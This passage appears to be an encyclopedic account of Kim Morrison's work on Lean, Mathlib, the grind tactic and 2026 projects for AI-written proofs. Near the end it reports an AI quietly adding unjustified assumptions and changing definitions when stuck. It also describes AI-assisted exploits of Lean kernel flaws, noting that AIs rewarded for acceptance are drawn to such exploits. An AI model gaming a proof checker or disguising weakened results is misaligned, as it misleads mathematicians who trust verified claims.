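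Morrison also taught newcomers, giving the opening session, *Welcome + 1st Lean proof*, at "Lean for the Curious Mathematician", a workshop that assumed no previous knowledge of Lean.

### The move to Lean 4

Lean's developers started work on Lean 4 in April 2018, when Mathlib was less than a year old and written in Lean 3. The community opened a second repository for a Lean 4 version of the library in May 2021, while the Lean 3 version kept growing and passed 10,000 contributions that August. The community finished moving the library in July 2023, according to Lean FRO's *About* page, which credits the community as a whole and does not specify Morrison's share.

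The move also changed how contributors organize the library. Mathlib relies on type classes, like `Category` above, to record facts such as "the integers form a commutative ring" so that Lean can find them automatically. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues explain in *Growing Mathlib* (2025) that Lean 4 searches for these facts differently, partly because of lessons from Mathlib. Some mistakes that used to trigger a warning from a separate checking program now stop the code from compiling.

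The balance between short code and fast code also shifted toward speed. Mathlib used to have combined classes for structures with both an algebraic operation and an order. The possible combinations multiplied as kinds of algebra and order were added, and even a search for a purely algebraic fact had to go through the ordered versions. Separate classes for algebra and order avoid this, but contributors have to write out more assumptions in each theorem.

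According to Morrison's résumé, their ANU professorship ended in early 2020. The Lean community biography lists the Lean FRO directly after ANU and gives no dates, so it is unclear who employed Morrison for some of the time in between, or exactly when they joined the Lean FRO, which did not exist before July 2023.

### The Lean FRO

Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in the same month the community finished the port. A focused research organization is a nonprofit set up like a startup to solve one scientific or technical problem. The Lean FRO's parent body is Convergent Research. In *The Lean Focused Research Organization*, Ullrich described a five-year mission to improve how well Lean handles large projects, how easy it is to use, and how much of a proof it can find automatically.

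The Lean FRO's first funders were Simons Foundation International, Richard Merkin and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which had also funded MathOverflow. In July 2025 Alex Gerko gave $10 million, half to the Lean FRO and half to a new Mathlib Initiative. The Lean FRO hired eleven people in its first year and employed 20 engineers by June 2026.

The Lean FRO reported that in that first year it had merged 1,545 code changes and added omega, a tactic for arithmetic with whole numbers. It also acknowledged that new releases had slowed Mathlib down in places, that staff had been slow to respond to new users' problems, and that the reference manual was unfinished. It promised to spend more on Mathlib in the second year.

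Morrison's job there seems to combine programming with a lot of user support. Morrison helped design and write grind (described below), gave a talk on it at the community's January 2026 meeting, and answers questions from people whose proofs it cannot finish.

Morrison also sits on the Lean community's admin team, which oversees Mathlib. Members of all the community's teams elect the admin team every year, each with an equal vote. It decides how the community should make decisions and tries to resolve disputes. Four of its nine current members, including Morrison, also hold positions at the Lean FRO. This overlap makes it easier for Mathlib's volunteers to reach Lean's developers, but it also gives one organization a large presence on a body meant to represent Lean's users.

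### How grind works

A tactic is a command in Lean that builds part of a proof automatically. De Moura and Morrison developed the tactic grind, which the Lean FRO released with Lean 4.22 in August 2025. They modelled it on SMT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. De Moura had earlier created Z3, one of the best-known SMT solvers.

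The Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares the method to a shared whiteboard. Grind records the user's assumptions and the negation of the statement it is trying to prove, then looks for a contradiction. Several procedures in turn use the facts on the board and add new ones. One merges equal terms, another applies known theorems, and others split the problem into cases or do arithmetic. When grind succeeds, it produces an ordinary Lean proof, which the kernel checks.

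The reference has an example small enough to follow by hand:

```
def f (n : Nat) : Nat := n + 1
def g (n : Nat) : Nat := n - 1

@[grind =]
theorem gf : ∀ x : Nat, g (f x) = x := by simp [f, g]

example {a b : Nat} (h : f b = a) : g a = b := by grind
```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers. The function f adds 1 and g subtracts 1, so applying f and then g gives back the original number. The theorem `gf` states this, and the tag `@[grind =]` lets grind use it whenever a term of the form g (f x) appears. The last line calls grind to prove that if f b = a, then g a = b.

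1. Grind writes f b = a on the board, along with the opposite of the goal, g a ≠ b.
2. Because f b and a are equal, it puts them in one group.
3. The term g a does not look like g (f x). But a is in the same group as f b, so g a counts as g (f b), which has the right form with x = b.
4. Grind applies `gf` to b and adds the fact g (f b) = b.
5. Equal inputs give equal outputs, so g a = g (f b). Now g a, g (f b) and b are all in one group.
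6. This contradicts g a ≠ b, and the proof is complete.

Steps 2 and 5 use congruence closure, the procedure that merges equal terms. Lean's older tactic simp replaces one side of an equation with the other and discards the original, so the direction matters. Grind keeps both sides, and its other procedures can use either.

Steps 3 and 4 are an example of E-matching, which means matching a theorem's pattern while treating equal terms as interchangeable. The choice of pattern can determine whether grind succeeds. Suppose f b = a and f c = a, and the goal is b = c. Grind fails with the theorem as tagged above, because g does not appear in the problem. If the user makes f x the pattern instead, grind adds g (f b) = b and g (f c) = c. Since f b = f c, it follows that b = c.

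Patterns can also be too broad. The Lean Language Reference's *E‑matching* chapter describes three list theorems that trigger one another endlessly, with each round producing a longer term. Users can add conditions that stop this, and a command checks for such loops.

Lean's grind tactic sometimes has to split a problem into cases. Suppose "if c then x else y" equals 0, and the goal is to show that x = 0 or y = 0. Grind assumes that neither is 0, can deduce nothing further, and so tries both values of c. If c is true, x must be 0, and if c is false, y must be 0, so both cases contradict the assumption. In The Lean Language Reference's *Case Analysis*, grind proves this with a limit of one extra branch and fails with a limit of zero. The limit matters because each new branch is another problem to solve.

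### Arithmetic and algebra

A separate solver handles linear arithmetic with whole numbers, where variables may be added and multiplied by constants but not by each other. One example in the reference asks for a proof that no whole numbers satisfy

27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45 and −10 ≤ 7x − 9y ≤ 4.

Fractions can satisfy both conditions, for instance x = 1 and y = 1.3, so it is not enough to reason about the inequalities as if x and y were real numbers. By hand, one can eliminate x:

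7(11x + 13y) − 11(7x − 9y) = 190y.

The left side lies between 7 × 27 − 11 × 4 = 145 and 7 × 45 + 11 × 10 = 425, so y can only be 1 or 2. If y = 1, the first condition forces x = 2, and then 7x − 9y = 5, which is one too high. If y = 2, the same condition forces x = 1, and then 7x − 9y = −11, which is one too low. Grind proves this automatically. Its integer solver is complete, meaning it can in principle settle every problem of this type.

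Another solver works with polynomial equations. If a + b + c = 3, a² + b² + c² = 5 and a³ + b³ + c³ = 7, grind can prove that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = 9. To check this by hand, square the first equation and subtract the second, which gives ab + bc + ca = 2. The standard identities for sums of powers then give

7 = 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 + 3abc, so 3abc = −2,

a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = 3 × 7 − 2 × 5 − 2 = 9.

Grind instead uses a general method that turns the given equations into a Gröbner basis, a form that a computer can use to test whether another equation follows from them.

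A harder test for grind came from Morrison's own research. Morrison, Emily Peters and Noah Snyder had studied categories whose maps are diagrams built from points where three strands meet, much like the graphs in Morrison's thesis. Certain relations between these diagrams force an equation between three numerical parameters. In *The grind Tactic*, de Moura (2025) reported that grind can prove this step in milliseconds.

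### What grind cannot do

Grind is a poor choice for puzzles with a huge number of combinations, such as a Sudoku written as 200 true-or-false variables, because they can require thousands or millions of case splits. Another Lean tactic, bv_decide, passes such problems to a specialized outside program and then checks the answer inside Lean.

The integer solver also has difficulty with products of variables. It treats x × x as a new, unrelated variable, so it cannot prove even that x × x ≥ 0. Bentkamp (2026), in *Using grind for nonlinear arithmetic*, wanted to prove that if x and y are natural numbers no larger than 4, then their product is at most 2,000. He suggested adding general theorems about multiplication as patterns. Morrison advised against it and said the team planned to add proper support but was "not very far along".

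A change to grind can also break a proof that used to work. This does not make any accepted theorem false, but somebody has to repair the file. In *Kim Morrison*, a 2026 chat thread about Morrison's talk on grind, Chris Henson said this had happened to him a few times, often because he had asked too much of the tactic. When another participant wanted to add their own solver, Morrison replied that grind's internals were still changing too often to offer a stable way to do this.

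### Use in Mathlib and by AI systems

By January 2026, five months after grind's release, Mathlib contained more than 2,800 uses of it, according to de Moura's *The State of Lean* (2026). *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) compared grind with other tools on problems about integers and natural numbers. Grind came second to the paper's own tool, QuerySMT, and ahead of Lean-SMT. The conditions were not quite equal. Grind had stricter limits on which theorems it could take as input, but it benefited from tags specifying how to use them. Lean-SMT had no special support for natural numbers.

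De Moura argued that better tactics would help AI systems as well as people. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, wrote its proofs with the same Lean tactics people use. A stronger tactic lets a prover do in one step what would otherwise take several. In September 2025, de Moura expected AI systems to make grind a key tactic "within months".

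AI might also improve grind itself, but the first attempts suggest this is not easy. In *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the right case split from features of the problem, but their four models did no better than chance. Changing grind's choices throughout also helped little, because a change that helped one proof could break another. They had more success when they ran the standard version first and intervened only if it failed, so that no existing proof was lost. One addition looked ahead before choosing a split and proved five theorems on which grind had run out of time. Another filtered the theorems grind tried to apply, which solved slightly more problems and ran about 5% faster.

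## AI-written proofs and verified software, 2026

By 2026 AI systems were writing whole Lean libraries as well as single proofs. Hales (2026) described the scale in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can pack, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI produced in 11 days. Nobody can read that much code closely, and Morrison worked on several projects in 2026 to help cope with this.

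### lean-zip

The earliest was lean-zip, a compression library on Morrison's GitHub account. An early version of its page describes code that lets Lean programs call existing compression libraries written in C. Ten AI agents then wrote a version of one of those libraries, zlib, in Lean and proved it correct. It is unclear how closely Morrison directed the agents.

With shorter names, one of the main theorems is:

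```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `data` is any sequence of bytes, `level` is any compression setting, and `small` requires the data to be under one gigabyte. The last line means that compressing the data and then decompressing the result gives back the original without an error.

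This theorem would also hold for a program that copied its input without compressing it. Other proofs in lean-zip cover the standard compression format and its checksums. De Moura (2026) added in *Lean*, a talk at the University of Washington, that the AI's version had passed zlib's test suite.

Kiran Gopinathan tested the lean-zip library in April 2026 and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the test would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it fail. Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the C code that Lean had generated from the library.

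They did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file labelled as containing several exabytes of data could make the program try to reserve that much memory and crash.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. Such sizes are 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file gave n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23, so the program read data into a space far too small for it. A fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan wrote.

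The 105 million fuzzing runs without a memory error are a good result for code that AI agents wrote, though they cannot show that the code has no errors. Fuzzing found nothing that contradicted the proofs, but users of lean-zip also depend on the archive reader and the runtime, which the theorem does not cover.

### A library without reviewers

AI agents also send their work to Mathlib, where volunteers review each submission for design as well as correctness. The blog post *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* reported that the number of open submissions was rising, partly because of AI coding tools. Maintainers also complained of more spam, although the blogger could not find figures tracking it over time.

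Late in 2025 Morrison and Johan Commelin drafted a plan for a separate library called merely-true, which would require only that its contents be proved. Software would accept, without human review, any submission that compiled without errors, extra axioms or `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Contributors would need an account with an identifiable owner, and they could rewrite or delete one another's work. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the maintainers would delete any files that no longer compiled and hope that AI agents would repair and restore them.

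Morrison and Commelin wrote that the library might be useful as shared training data and "perhaps even as a source for human mathematics". They expected little of its quality or longevity at first. The blogger liked the plan but worried that large parts of the library would regularly disappear, and that AI companies would rather keep private libraries.

On 4 February 2026 Morrison told the Lean community that they and Commelin had "never launched" it. Morrison was responding to *sloplib*, a discussion Buzzard (2026) had started that morning. Buzzard needed a lot of material on elliptic curves for his project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and progress was slow. He asked what would go wrong if AI filled a copy of Mathlib with long, ugly but complete proofs and also maintained it. AI could not work on problems in the Langlands program, a network of conjectures centred on number theory,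 because Lean did not yet have the definitions to state them. He guessed that fewer than 1,000 definitions would be enough to state the big new theorems in every area, and that a sloppy library could have them in months instead of years.

Joseph Myers replied that the sloppiness would compound. If every layer of a theory is ten times as long as it should be, a theory with three layers is 1,000 times as long. Michael Rothgang said that in differential geometry finding the right definitions is the hardest part, and he did not want an AI to improvise them. Shreyas Srinivas had asked an AI to formalize a well-known theorem about distributed computing. When it got stuck, it added absurdly strong assumptions to the intermediate results, and when Srinivas objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions. Chris Birkbeck feared that people would stop contributing to Mathlib,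 because they would get little credit for tidying up something an AI had already proved.

Bryan Wang pointed out that people would write Lean code with AI anyway, so one shared library might be better than many divergent ones. Alex Kontorovich expected that other AI agents could clean up the code. He also relayed Christian Szegedy's argument that mathematics is self-correcting, because if a definition is wrong, later theorems that depend on it will fail and somebody will notice.

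Seven months later, the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem showed that AI could write very long proofs that Lean accepts. That weakens the objection that AI would get stuck, but not the one about definitions.

### Tau Ceti

In July 2026 the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative launched Tau Ceti, a library in which AIs write all the code. Unlike merely-true, it has a plan and a review process.

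1. Mathematicians write a roadmap for an area, mostly in ordinary language, and other people review it. Both can use AI assistance. Current roadmaps include partial differential equations, reductive algebraic groups and knot Floer homology.
2. A contributor runs an AI agent, which picks a task. It gives maintenance and reviews priority over new mathematics and avoids topics that someone else has claimed.
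3. The agent writes Lean code and submits it, adding at most 3,000 lines at a time.
4. Software compiles the code and checks it for style and for extra axioms.
5. AI reviewers judge the submission by rules that people have written. The rules tell them to look for wrong formal statements and for vacuous ones, such as a theorem about even primes greater than 2, which is true only because there are none.
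6. The reviewers approve the code, block it or ask for changes. Approved code must pass further tests before it enters the library.

The project has built a system to start the reviews automatically but has switched it off for now, so contributors start them by hand.

By November, a single file in Tau Ceti drew on 250,000 lines of the project, so the whole project was longer than that. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines. AI-written proofs tend to be long, so Tau Ceti probably contains much less than a tenth as much mathematics as Mathlib.

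The project aims for correct, reusable code. It does not try to match Mathlib's clarity or elegance, which it regards as human work. Mathlib's contributors may adapt any of this code, but Tau Ceti will not send them material. The project considers AI-written definitions untrustworthy at first, but hopes people will trust them as more theorems build on them. This reasoning is close to Szegedy's and has the same weakness, since a slightly wrong definition may support many theorems before anyone notices the error.

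Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code. The project covers the first checks and reviews for individuals, although it admits "we don't really have a budget even for this". It wants large contributors to cover reviews later, with money or access to their own models. It also acknowledges that the cost of AI makes it harder for people without funding to enter research, and has no solution yet.

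Morrison's employer runs Tau Ceti, but the *TauCetiProject* page lists no public members and the project's description names no founders, so neither shows Morrison's own part in it.

### Hex and Lean Eval

Hex, also released in July, is a family of libraries for computer algebra. People write the specifications, which state precisely what each program should do, and AI agents write the programs and prove that the programs meet the specifications. The Lean FRO says the resulting programs already compete with the best unverified software. Its roadmap does not name anyone in charge of Hex either.

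Lean Eval, launched in June, is a public benchmark of theorems that AI systems must prove in Lean. Its *Problems* catalogue lists Morrison as the submitter of several, including the Brouwer fixed-point theorem. This theorem says that if the points of a bounded convex set that includes its boundary, such as a solid ball, move continuously without leaving the set, some point ends up where it started.

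The one-dimensional case is easy. If f is continuous and sends the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, then f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1. It must therefore equal 0 somewhere in the interval, and at that point f(x) = x. Higher dimensions need topology. If a continuous map f from a ball to itself moved every point, one could draw a ray from each f(x) through x and follow it to the surface. Sending each x to the point where its ray meets the surface would map the whole ball continuously onto its surface while leaving every surface point fixed, which is impossible.

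Mathlib did not have the theorem when Morrison submitted it, but Lean proofs existed elsewhere, so an AI that solves the problem may partly be recalling one of them. Other entries are much harder, including Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the Lean FRO, in July somebody submitted a 1.2-million-line disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, written by AI with human help.

### Palomar

With so many AI-written proofs in circulation, even experts need time to check whether a collection of Lean files proves what its owner claims. Palomar, a public registry for such claims, opened on 18 August 2026. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, compared it to a preprint server for Lean proofs and explained that a submission contains a short "challenge" file that states the result in Lean, a "solution" of any length that proves it, and a third file that describes it in ordinary language.

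A program called Comparator checks that the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge file and uses only permitted axioms. A large language model then judges whether the description matches the formal statement. Tao stressed that these checks fall well short of peer review.

Tao's own entry, on Sendov's conjecture, shows what each check can detect. The conjecture is that if a polynomial of degree at least two has all its zeros in the disk of radius 1 around the origin, then every zero is within distance 1 of a point where the derivative is zero. For example, z² − 1 has zeros at 1 and −1, and its derivative, 2z, is zero at 0, which is exactly 1 away from both.

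If a challenge file mistakenly used "less than 1", z² − 1 would be a counterexample, and no valid proof could exist. If it used "within distance 2", the statement would be true and easy to prove, because the zeros of the derivative also lie in the disk, and no two points of the disk are more than 2 apart. Comparator would accept a proof of that statement, and only the language model or a human reader could detect that it was not Sendov's conjecture.

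Palomar limits the challenge file to 1,000 lines so that people can feasibly check it. The file can only use definitions from Lean, Mathlib, Tau Ceti or the computer science library CSLib, and Palomar flags any from the last two. Palomar leaves people to judge novelty, importance and faithfulness to a published source.

According to the Lean FRO's timeline, Morrison launched Palomar. Tao, who announced it, lists Morrison among nine members of its scientific advisory board. Neither Palomar's home page, *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics*, nor its guide for submitters names a founder. The two accounts are compatible, and the Lean FRO is in a good position to know who launched the registry because it helped set it up and employs Morrison.

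### Wrong or incomplete statements

All these projects assume that if Lean has checked a proof, it does not matter who wrote it. Buzzard examined this assumption in a blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He began with a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because in Lean 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

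A true formal statement of the wrong theorem is more dangerous than a false statement, because it can be proved. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 results came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

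Even an expert cannot always check the statement of a formal theorem. The company Axiom used Tau Ceti for its formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases. He considered the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement was right. It is good evidence because a wrong list of groups would usually make the theorem false, but it does not rule out every mistake, since an error in the definitions might produce a different true theorem.

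### The kernel flaw of July 2026

The checker itself can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the invalid disproof because of a gap in how it checked one kind of definition. The same gap could be used to prove any statement.

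Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip, traced the problem and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour later, according to de Moura's account, which a reader excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the forum Tildes. They released the fix the same day.

The usual safeguards had not helped. Comparator accepted proofs that used the flaw. The independent checker Nanoda did not have the same flaw, but Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that Kumar had exploited an unrelated one in Nanoda at the same time. Comparator had protected against another kernel flaw, which Patrick Hulin found earlier in July with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting that flaw required running hostile code alongside the kernel, and Comparator keeps the two apart, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

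De Moura warned that this was "going to keep happening" because AIs are very good at exploiting flaws in kernels (Openwall, 2026). An AI rewarded whenever Lean accepts its work has an incentive to look for such flaws, which a mathematician writing an honest proof is unlikely to find by accident.

AI also helps find the gaps first. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), released in September, fixed three kernel flaws that AI testing had uncovered and added further checks. The Lean FRO also plans a simple command that rechecks a proof with several independently written kernels. A false proof would then have to get past every kernel, which is much harder, although Kumar had already gotten false proofs past two.

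Hales addressed the reliability of Lean's logic. Lean uses type theory, while most mathematicians learn set theory. He cited a 1997 paper by B. Werner, which showed that one can translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Werner's result is reassuring about the logic, but the July flaw was a mistake in a program that implements it.

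Buzzard thought AI-written Lean code is important evidence once somebody has tested it, but that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's papers. He rejected both the view that Lean code makes a paper certainly correct and the view that the flaw makes Lean's approval nearly worthless.
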